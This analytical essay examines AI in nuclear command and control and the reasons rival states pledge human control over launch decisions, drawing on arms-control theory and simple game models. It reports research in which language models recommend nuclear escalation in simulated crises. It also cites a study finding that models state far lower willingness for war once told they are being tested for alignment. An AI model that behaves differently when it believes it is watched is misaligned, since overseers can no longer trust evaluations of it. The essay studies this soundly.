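# Why States Cooperate on AI in Nuclear Command and Control: Threat Perception and Institutions

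## Nuclear command and control, and what AI could change in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends or withholds the order. Since 2022, governments that agree on almost nothing else about nuclear arms have agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, must decide whether to use them. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised this in some form, all except Israel and North Korea. The United States and China did so jointly in Lima in November 2024. Yet most of the same governments have rejected similar wording at the United Nations. Why rivals make the promise in some settings and reject it in others depends partly on what the promise covers, and understanding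 that requires some knowledge of what happens between the first sign of a missile and the order to fire.

### From the sensor to the launch order

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five functions of the American nuclear command and control system. Two, maintaining the forces and drafting war plans, go on every day. The other three, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces, begin when a warning arrives. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, adds that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, so any short account leaves a lot out.

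Early warning starts when a satellite or radar picks up something that may be a missile, and software has to separate it from everything else in view. Militaries have automated parts of this for decades with rules that programmers wrote in advance. In this setting, AI usually means a system that has learned from large amounts of data instead. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, in an October 2025 commentary for the Singapore institute RSIS, expect such systems to identify threats faster and more accurately. They also warn that learning systems need vast amounts of good data, while states keep NC3 data secret, and that a system given data unlike what it was trained on may mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack.

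In the next stage, assessment, officers must judge whether the signal is real by comparing it with other evidence, such as intelligence reports, enemy force movements and recent political events. AI could merge these sources far faster than a staff can. Much of this evidence comes from surveillance and intelligence systems outside NC3 that already use AI, and Shanahan worries that leaders may not know an algorithm has shaped the information they see.

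Planners then turn the picture of the situation into advice by drawing up courses of action. A language model could draft these, compare them or predict the enemy's reply. The use of AI in conventional war suggests how much it could speed up this work. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), American commanders in the war against Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool, to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

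The president makes the launch decision in the United States, and the chairman of the Central Military Commission makes it in China. An AI system could make it only if the leader had delegated it beforehand. The next step is transmitting the order, whether to fire or to stop. A modest use of AI in this step is to predict which component of the network will fail. A more far-reaching use is to let a machine release the order, or the authority to give it, once certain conditions hold, as the Soviet Perimeter system partly did.

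### Two different promises

The pledge bars AI only from the launch decision, though people often shorten it to "no AI in NC3". Chris McGuire, who pressed for such a pledge inside the Biden administration, calls the shortened version "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He wants AI throughout NC3, especially in early warning, with only the decision left to the president. Under the pledge, a state can still use AI in its radars, message networks and maintenance schedules, where a ban across NC3 would require removing it. The state can also let AI write the options, provided that a person picks one.

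The official American wording falls somewhere between. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the administration's nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers transmission. The promise allows AI in those steps but requires a person to be involved, without specifying what the person must do or which actions count as critical. The Lima sentence mentions only the decision. So if an AI system wrote a threat assessment that reached the leader unchecked, that would arguably break the American promise but not the one made in Lima.

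It is hard to establish how far AI has entered NC3. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but a month later Mennesson and Harjani wrote for RSIS that both China and the United States had been exploring this. Some of the disagreement depends on the word "directly", since Shanahan also thinks that AI in neighbouring systems is almost certain. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, who told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep AI out.

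There is a little evidence about China's use of AI in the nuclear decision itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. However, the military is unlikely to advertise such a project in a public tender, and the finding doesn't cover the other steps in the command and control chain.

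### Disaster without launch authority

An AI system can do harm without controlling a launch. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, trace one way this could happen with an event tree, a method nuclear engineers use to estimate the odds of a reactor accident. The tree starts with an AI system that "hallucinates" threat data, confidently reporting something that is not there. Other systems may correct the error. If they don't, operators may catch it by checking the source data. If the operators miss it too, somebody bases a strike recommendation on the false data.

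Written as a formula, with one term added for the leader's own choice, the yearly risk from this path is

f × a × b × c

where f is the number of false threats a year, a the chance that the backup systems miss one, b the chance that the operators then pass it on, and c the chance that the leader acts on it. Saltini and Pan suggest that states might agree to hold the total risk of accidental launch, over all such paths, below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Some invented numbers show how demanding that is. With one false threat a year, and with backup systems and operators that each miss one in a hundred, a false attack reaches the leader once in 10,000 years. To meet the target the leader would still have to reject at least 999 of every 1,000 such warnings, with minutes to think about each.

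A human in the loop therefore lowers the risk only to the extent that the person catches errors, and AI can make the person worse at catching them. If a backup system was trained on the same data as the first, it will tend to make the same mistake, and *a* is no longer small. If operators come to trust the machine, *b* rises. Saltini and Pan concede that their method handles human and organisational failings poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with any confidence. The tree is probably more useful for showing where failures can occur than for calculating the risk.

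There is some experimental evidence for over-trust in AI, known as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI system or a human analyst, then offered an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. They did so 14 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for a group of 702 young people from nine countries with some university education. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. These results are mildly encouraging about training, but the task did not involve nuclear weapons, and the researchers surveyed the two groups three years apart.

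Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research that found people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore fail to question a warning system that has been right for twenty years.

The standard example of someone who questioned the machine is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when an early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Petrov concluded that the computer had made an error and did not send the warning up the chain. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, think that if he had reported it, the Soviet leadership could have ordered retaliation at once. Nobody can test that, and Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz also worry that a future officer, using a better system with a longer record of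 correct warnings, may simply believe it, and this concern is easier to assess.

Two other cases complicate the lesson that people should overrule computers. In 1983 Soviet officials relied on VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. They had fed it selected data that confirmed their existing fears, and its output contributed to the alarm during a NATO exercise, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness. People were involved at every stage of this process. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

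Time pressure makes all of this worse. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, could cut it to less than 10. Pledges about the launch decision don't cover this use of AI because it is in the attacker's missile rather than in any state's NC3, but it could still remove the time an officer like Petrov would need to question a warning.

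Finally, an enemy could tamper with the data from which a warning system learns, causing it to report false attacks or miss real ones. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not fully protect it, as the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's Natanz plant showed. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics. Some teams had a way to hack into the opponent's NC3, and many used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with such access launched a nuclear attack. The games concerned hacking in general, but they are relevant to AI because each AI component gives hackers another target.

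### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the data on AI itself concern the advice step, because anyone can give a language model the role of adviser and ask it what to do. The study by Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, appeared in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The team varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. It gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between doing nothing, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force.

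No model chose nuclear use in as many as 2 percent of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude never chose it. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model, and nearly all of those answers were threats. The country being advised affected this share more than the sentences added to apply pressure. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, while the added sentences changed no model's share by more than about 8 percentage points.

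The models' inconsistency should trouble a potential user most, because a model that can give different answers to the same question is a poor source of advice, whatever its average answer. The five runs of a single escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in one run and a non-nuclear option in another.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a multiple-choice question in English is very different from a crisis, that no human experts answered the same questions for comparison, and that the questions have no correct answers. The fixed options also left out answers the models would otherwise give. When the team added a "none of the above" option to a sample of the prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases in the arms control scenarios, each time to propose cooperation with conditions. The results also vary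 with language. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* summarises a separate finding, from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

An earlier and much better-known study pointed to greater danger. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders through 21 games. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, in 95 percent of the games. The press reported this figure as how often the models reached for nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers repeats it. Actual use was still frequent. Each model used tactical weapons in 64 to 86 percent of its games, but a model deliberately chose all-out strategic war only once. Deadlines made a great difference, with GPT-5.2 crossing the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game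 that had a time limit. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and had something to lose, whereas Jensen's answered a single question. That may explain much of the gap between the two sets of results, though nobody has tested this.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a full-scale war against another country, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average fell from about 21 to 7 when he added one sentence telling them this was a test of their alignment with human values.

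AI Frontiers argues that this research is irrelevant because no political leader would ask a chatbot about the most important decision of his or her life, let alone obey it. This is persuasive about the leader, but much less so about the analyst six levels down who uses a language model to summarise the overnight intelligence, which is the use that Shanahan and Jensen and colleagues have in mind. Although none of these experiments estimates the odds of a nuclear war, they do give a reason to want to know which parts of an assessment a model wrote.

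### Why a state might want automation

Some strategists argue that, even given these risks of automation, the case for promising to keep people in charge is not obvious, so the promise needs explaining.

The oldest argument for automation is that it could make retaliation more certain. Nuclear deterrence depends on the enemy believing that a first strike will be answered. If a strike could kill the leaders or cut their communications before they respond, the enemy has a reason to strike first. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons had shortened the time for a response so much that the United States might need an automated system of its own. Very few scholars go that far. More accept the weaker claim that AI in early warning could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks and so give the leader more time.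 Using AI this way is compatible with human control of the launch decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz examine a third, more unsettling reason, which is that the danger itself can be an advantage. Using nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed enemy would be close to suicide, so the enemy may not believe a threat to do it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the contest to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then knows that he is the one who has to swerve. An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because a computer would not hold back from a ruinous launch unless somebody had programmed it to.

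They ran three survey experiments in Britain to find out whether the people being threatened would see it that way. All three used the same scenario, set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In the first version the warning is vague. In the others he explicitly threatens to use nuclear weapons, and either keeps the decision himself or announces that an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack.

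The first experiment, on 800 members of the public in September 2023, gave the clearest results. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. When a computer rather than Putin held the decision, the average respondent put the probability of nuclear use about 12 points higher, and the share who strongly opposed defying him rose from 10.9 to 20 percent.

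The wording of that experiment was strongly leading, because it told people that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the phrase from two later surveys, one of about 1,060 members of the public and one of 117 members of Parliament. Across all three surveys, they claim only "somewhat inconsistent" evidence that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, and it is hard to see how a real government would prove this to an enemy. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they made the public more hostile to it and more supportive of military spending. Members of the public, though not the MPs, thought an automated system was more likely to start a war by accident.

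Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated threats, and the effect may well be small outside a questionnaire. But even a small effect would mean that a state that promises human control gives up a tool it might one day have wanted. AI Frontiers, by contrast, holds that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping could agree so easily because neither would ever have considered handing over the decision. If that is right, they gave up nothing by promising. I read the evidence as showing that automated threats have some value to a state, but not enough to call them attractive.

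### Treaties, hotlines and statements

The promise is a political statement, the weakest form of commitment between rivals. Arms control sets agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some means of checking that each side complies. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that makes one side less likely to misread the other but does not limit weapons or their use. A political statement declares an intention. It is not legally binding, and it need not limit weapons, reduce the risk of misreading, or set up any channel or procedure.

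The pledges on AI are political statements. Mennesson and Harjani describe the Lima text as a political declaration, not a treaty. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into the two governments' separate accounts of a meeting was a win, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement". Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, but it is domestic law, and Congress can change it without China's consent.

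Turning the pledge into arms control would be hard because, as Saltini and Pan note, there would be no simple way to verify it even if every nuclear-armed state made it. Inspectors can count missiles and bombers, but they cannot tell from a computer's appearance whether it runs an AI model, and NC3 is among the last things a state would open to a rival. Saltini and Pan propose a shared ceiling on the probability of accidental launch, but that would also be hard to verify, since each state would have to calculate its own figure and the others would have to believe it.

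Confidence-building looks more feasible, because states could begin by telling each other how they interpret "human control" and at which steps they require it. But even that would mean discussing how each military is building AI into its forces, which Vaddi calls the "hard stuff" and which both sides guard closely.

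## Four explanations of why rivals agree

There are four main explanations of why rivals would exchange a promise that neither can check. The first is that both governments fear the same catastrophe. The second is that officials, experts and standing forums bring about agreement by preparing texts and building trust between summits. The third, put forward by sceptics, is that states promise only what they already intended to do. The fourth is that leaders may agree because they will not share launch authority with a machine and want to appear responsible. All four can contribute to the same agreement, but they lead to different expectations about when rivals agree, who drafts the text, what each side gives up and what it refuses.

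### Fear of the same catastrophe

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the basic argument for shared fear. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and the political scientist Morton Halperin treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. Two states can oppose each other on almost everything and still both lose from a war that neither intended. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) adopt Schelling's point that war is not a zero-sum game, so some outcomes are better for both sides. On this reasoning, because American missiles were aimed at Moscow, Moscow had a selfish interest in the safety of American launch procedures.

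The political scientist Arthur Stein made the idea more precise in the early 1980s by separating two kinds of problem. In a "dilemma of common interests", both states would gain from an arrangement but each does better by cheating on it, so they need rules, monitoring and penalties. In a "dilemma of common aversions", both want above all to avoid one particular outcome, and they only have to agree on how to avoid it. The usual example is driving on the left or the right, where the choice matters little and nobody gains by breaking the convention once everyone follows it. If accidental nuclear war is a common aversion, a statement without inspectors could be enough, and the AI pledges take that form.

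The comparison with traffic is limited. A driver on the wrong side of the road finds out within seconds, but if a state secretly automated part of its launch system, both it and its rival might notice nothing wrong for twenty years.

History partly supports the argument from fear. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe write that from 1944 to 1951 the shock of the atomic bomb won a serious hearing for proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The best known was the Baruch Plan, under which states would have surrendered dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The plan failed, and Boudreaux and colleagues, in another of the reviewed works, attribute the Soviet rejection to a belief that it would cement American dominance. They contrast it with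 the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which in their account became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw a benefit in stopping the spread of the weapons. The comparison suggests that fear has to be mutual to produce an agreement, since the widespread fear of 1946, when only one side had the bomb, did not produce one.

War on the Rocks (2026) applies the argument to the United States and China. Both governments presumably want to win the AI race, but neither wants AI to start a war by accident, especially a nuclear one.

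Even when both sides are afraid, they still have to agree on terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on another of Schelling's points, the tension between what both sides gain from cooperating and each side's wish for the best deal it can get. Two governments may both want to avoid an accident and still spend years arguing over who should give up what, or hold out in the hope that the other is more frightened.

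### Officials, experts and standing forums

Robert Keohane's theory of international institutions begins with this problem of reaching terms. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) uses "regime" to mean the rules and procedures around which governments' expectations settle on some issue. To make an agreement, each side must find out what the other wants, draft something both can accept, and judge whether the other will keep its word. A regime can help with this even when the governments dislike each other. It makes agreements easier to reach because the officials already know each other, have a format for their meetings and can start from an earlier text. It also gives each government a reason to keep its promises, since a breach on one matter will make the next negotiation harder.

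Peter Haas argued in 1992 that when a problem is new and technical, leaders may not know where their own interests lie, so they turn to people who claim to understand it. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and bring them into policy. If the network has members in both rival states, their governments can receive the same diagnosis at about the same time, as in Emanuel Adler's study of Cold War arms control experts.

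Matthijs Maas applied these ideas to military AI in 2019, drawing on the nuclear record. He argued that organised communities of experts can start arms control, and that norms can slow the spread of a technology once institutions adopt them. But he also expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise in complex systems even when nobody behaves badly, so he thought assurances of human control were largely inadequate. These conclusions are in tension, because experts may help to produce a promise that some of them believe will not work.

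Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, are in effect calling for a new community of this sort. They want AI researchers to take a leading role because diplomats lack the technical tools to define, let alone verify, limits on military AI. Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, summarised by Hatz, offers some evidence of how far such cooperation can go between rivals. Ding found that simple safety measures were easier to share, while complex ones required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

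Experts' influence is easy to overstate. They meet often, but most of their meetings produce nothing, and governments choose which experts to hear. When an expert's phrase appears in a communiqué, the expert may have persuaded a leader or may have supplied words for something the leader had already decided.

### Promises that cost little

In the early 1990s a number of scholars observed that states generally keep their international agreements with little enforcement, and concluded that good management mattered more than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the observation but not the conclusion. They argued that states may comply so well because they sign agreements that require little of them. In their account, the important feature of an agreement is its depth, or how far it moves a state from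 what it would have done anyway. A shallow agreement needs no enforcement because no state is tempted to break it, but a deep one gives each side more to gain by cheating and so needs stronger penalties.

Keohane's distinction between harmony and cooperation in *After Hegemony* strengthens the same challenge. In harmony, each government's preferred policy already suits the other, so neither has to adjust. Governments cooperate only when they change their behaviour to accommodate one another. If AI Frontiers is right about Biden and Xi, the Lima sentence recorded harmony rather than cooperation by this definition.

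Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania institute that favours new agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, concedes part of this, noting that governments have found the idea of an algorithm launching on its own "relatively easy to disavow". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, is far more hostile. It mocks academics who write as if hostile states were "willing to limit the capabilities they deem critical". It also complains that Washington, to protect the process, tends to overlook violations and keep observing agreements long after the other side has stopped. If that is right, a rival's signature is mainly a sign that it placed little value on what it gave up.

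Governments give up little by making the AI promise, but probably not nothing, since automated threats may have some value. A shallow promise can also become a deep one even if its wording stays the same. A government can sign when no machine is good enough to trust, and still be bound when one is, or when a rival's new missiles leave its leader only a few minutes to respond.

### Control and standing

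The idea that leaders are protecting their own authority usually appears in asides. War on the Rocks, for example, mentions in brackets that China views the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party. A ruler who has taken great care that no general can launch without him has the same reason to keep a machine from doing it. This motive helps explain why the promise might require little sacrifice, but it also means that the leader wants the restriction for himself, and would want it even if automation made the country safer. A general account of how little states give up leaves this out.

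Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows how much a leader may sacrifice for personal control. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. It nevertheless obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this, and as a result faced sanctions, air strikes and finally the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that nearly all the obstructed visits were to places that mattered to Saddam's safety, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his resistance as proof that he had weapons to hide.

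The second half of the explanation concerns reputation. Barnhart, in a study of the space race that Hatz includes, stresses how far prestige drove the United States and the Soviet Union to compete. Prestige can also push states towards agreement. Voters and other governments can understand a promise that people will decide about nuclear war without having it explained, and a government that signs a joint statement with a superpower is treated as its equal. The same concern could lead a government to reject a text that gives somebody else the credit.

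That flexibility is a weakness. If a concern for standing can explain both why leaders sign and why they refuse, no evidence could count against the explanation. To use it fairly, one has to say beforehand which audience the leader cares about and what would impress that audience.

### A worked illustration

A small game with invented numbers shows how the explanations fit together. Each of two states either keeps people deciding on nuclear use (H) or automates the decision (A). If both choose H, each gets 4. If only one automates, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both automate, each gets 1. Each state that automates also lowers both states' payoffs by *d*, for the risk of an accident that would hurt both. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

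| This state's choice | Rival chooses H | Rival chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| H | 4 | −*d* |
| A | 3 − *d* | 1 − 2*d* |

Against a rival that keeps people in charge, choosing H instead of A gains 4 − (3 − *d*), or 1 + *d*. Against a rival that automates, it gains −*d* − (1 − 2*d*), or *d* − 1, which is a loss if *d* is below 1. Let *p* be the chance that the rival chooses H. The expected gain from choosing H is then

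*p*(1 + *d*) + (1 − *p*)(*d* − 1) = 2*p* + *d* − 1

and H pays when *p* is above (1 − *d*)/2. With no accident risk, a state must think it more likely than not that its rival will keep people in charge. At *d* = 0.5, a one-in-four chance is the threshold. Once *d* reaches 1, H is at least as good as A whatever the rival does, and no agreement is needed.

Fear raises *d*, because a near miss, or a report that a warning system has hallucinated an attack, makes the accident cost look larger. Institutions can raise *p*, because officials who have met for years may convince each other that the promise is sincere. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and *d* is zero. The expected gain from H is −0.2, so the state automates. Raising either *d* to 0.3 or *p* to 0.55, with the other unchanged, makes the gain +0.1. An observer who saw only the outcome could not tell whether fear or reassurance had produced it.

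When *d* is 1 or more, the states are in what Keohane calls harmony, and a promise would only announce what both were going to do anyway. The desire for control and standing can be represented as an extra payoff, *r*, that a leader gets from choosing H, so the gain becomes 2*p* + *d* + *r* − 1. Leaders with a large enough *r* will keep the decision even if they neither fear accidents nor trust the rival.

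Raising the lone automater's payoff from 3 to 5 represents a real military advantage from automating. Against a rival that chooses H, the gain from H then falls to 4 − (5 − *d*), or *d* − 1. The gain is the same against a rival that automates, so the choice no longer depends on *p*, and H is better only if *d* exceeds 1. Below that level, both states would be better off if both kept people in charge, yet each does better by automating, whatever it expects the other to do. Trust alone cannot help, because being sure that the rival will keep its promise does not reduce the gain from breaking one's own. Stein thought this kind of problem required monitoring and penalties. If a state that automates faces a chance *q* of discovery and a penalty *c* if discovered, H is the better choice when *d* + *qc* exceeds 1. With *d* at 0.5 and a penalty of 2, the chance of discovery has to exceed one in four.

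A lot depends on whether 3 or 5 is closer to the truth. The weak and inconsistent effects in Schwartz and Horowitz's British surveys suggest 3. Lowther and McGiffin, who argue for automated retaliation, would presumably choose 5, at least for a state that expects a first strike to kill its leaders.

### Checking compliance exposes secrets

If automation is worth 5, the two states need a way to catch each other cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom find one because inspectors would also see things the inspected state wants to hide. They consider secret cheating, the common explanation for why arms control fails, incomplete, because a state that wants to be believed can let others in to look.

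Their formal model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. The first will keep an agreement only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, *τ* is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. *S* is the total value the agreement creates compared with having none, and *G* is what the new weapon would be worth to the cheater compared with its position after the deal collapses. The factor *δ*, which is below 1, discounts the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone learns of it or because the watcher catches it earlier. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain. A weapon that a state can build quickly and that would matter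 a great deal therefore requires close monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call a deal "closed" if states monitor each other only from outside, through satellites, spies and intercepted messages. In an "open" deal, states also admit inspectors, allow overflights or file reports. Opening up raises *τ*, but it may also reveal how to attack the monitored state or how weak its other forces are, and the monitoring state may then prefer exploiting that knowledge to keeping the deal. An agreement therefore requires a level of access that reveals enough to satisfy the monitoring state without endangering the monitored one. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

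The navies of the 1920s and 1930s fit this explanation well. The great powers limited large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and could not be hidden. They failed to limit armies and air forces because conscripts and airliners could move quickly from civilian to military use, and only inspectors could have tracked them. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, largely because it had let its stocks run down and feared that inspectors would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". That would have given France reason to doubt that Britain could honour its guarantee against a German attack.

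The same pattern appears in the Cold War. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, but succeeded in the SALT I strategic arms talks once satellites could count missiles in fixed silos. Satellites were not enough to verify the INF Treaty of 1987, because the intermediate-range missiles it eliminated were smaller and moved around on launchers. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers came to realise that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories with secrets about stealth and radar.

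The second round produced a narrower arrangement, with intrusive access to one production site and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Fujimoto and Benz describe similar equipment, which measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, two missiles that looked identical from outside. They add that no equivalent exists for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its output, but not well enough to satisfy experts on both sides.

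Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That coverage is impressive, but they judge how severe the trade-off was mainly from what policymakers believed and said. This is a weakness because a negotiator who dislikes a proposal for other reasons can always object that it would expose secrets. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off rules out inspections strict enough to satisfy them, which is plausible for the INF Treaty but harder to show in general.

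On this theory, inspections have to be more intrusive when the thing being limited is small, quick to deploy, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods, and they are more dangerous when it sits next to other secrets. Software in a launch network meets all of these conditions, so NC3 is close to the worst case for inspection. Better technology may not help much. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that AI and small satellites can collect and process more information about compliance, but that an enemy can use the same information.

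That leaves agreements without inspections, which can hold only when the temptation to break them is weak. Coe and Vaynman set aside as uninteresting the case of a state that would not arm even without a deal. According to the low-cost explanation, the pledge on launch decisions is such a case. Alternatively, states may be tempted, but so slightly that even poor monitoring and a modest penalty are enough to restrain them, in which case the pledge has some effect.

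### Why states wait to control new technology

Timing is a second obstacle. Arms control nearly always concerns weapons that at least one side already has. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper last revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) attributes this to secrecy rather than to states' inability to foresee what technology will do. A state that leads in a new technology hides its work so that rivals can't copy it, but the rivals hide theirs too, so the leader can't tell how close they are. While it believes its lead is safe, it sees no reason to accept limits. By the time it learns that others are catching up, the technology is emerging or already in use, and the leader is in a race it cannot win. Agreeing on limits in advance appeals only to an unusually far-sighted state that suspects early on that its lead will be short. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, two little-known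 cases (weather weapons and systems for launching from the deep sea) and new data on advance agreements since 1850.

Secrecy can badly mislead the side that relies on it, as the history of the atomic bomb shows. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also reviews, recounts how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that rivals in AI would stay close behind even a leader that guarded its work as tightly as Los Alamos did.

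Perry World House cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* for a related obstacle, which is that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is young. It nevertheless thinks that people frequently overstate the obstacles to agreements on AI. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover systems that remain unsettled for years. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) are more worried about speed, and warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. Both may be right, because laboratories can release models quickly even though an air force may need a decade to connect one to any nuclear system.

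The pledges on launch decisions came early by this standard, before any nuclear-armed state was known to have let AI decide whether to launch. By Canfil's reasoning, such early pledges should be rare, so either the governments were unusually far-sighted about a technology that would soon spread, or none of them thought a lead in automated launching was worth having.

### How to tell the explanations apart

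The explanations differ on four points that can be checked against the record. The table shows what one would expect to find if each explanation were the main cause.

| Main cause | Timing | Drafting | Concessions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Soon after a danger alarms both sides | Either side may propose; authorship matters little | Each gives up something it values | Texts that would not reduce the danger |
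| Institutions | After long contact; progress stops when channels close | Officials and experts; wording reappears from earlier papers | Traded in small steps over several rounds | Proposals that nobody prepared |
| Low cost | Whenever a meeting needs a result | Either side could have issued the text alone | None; military programmes carry on | Anything with checks, or wider than the launch decision |
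| Control and standing | When a leader has an audience that matters | Leaders' staff; disputes over credit and wording | None that touch the leader's authority | Outside scrutiny of that authority, or a rival's text |

Timing is the easiest evidence to observe and to misread. An agreement that follows a crisis fits the explanation based on fear, but crises also lead to summits, where leaders want something to announce. The evidence for fear is stronger if the governments had held talks on the same subject for years without result and then settled quickly after a scare. Domestic politics offers a rival to all four explanations. According to the New Books Network's summary (2026), Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. An agreement signed in the last weeks of an administration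 may owe more to the approaching end of its term than to any change in the danger.

Drafts can show where a phrase came from. If a sentence in a joint statement first appeared in a paper by experts from both countries, this supports the institutional explanation, though wording as plain as "human control" could match by coincidence. The evidence is stronger if an official had the paper, if the phrase is unusual, or if an earlier government draft lacked it.

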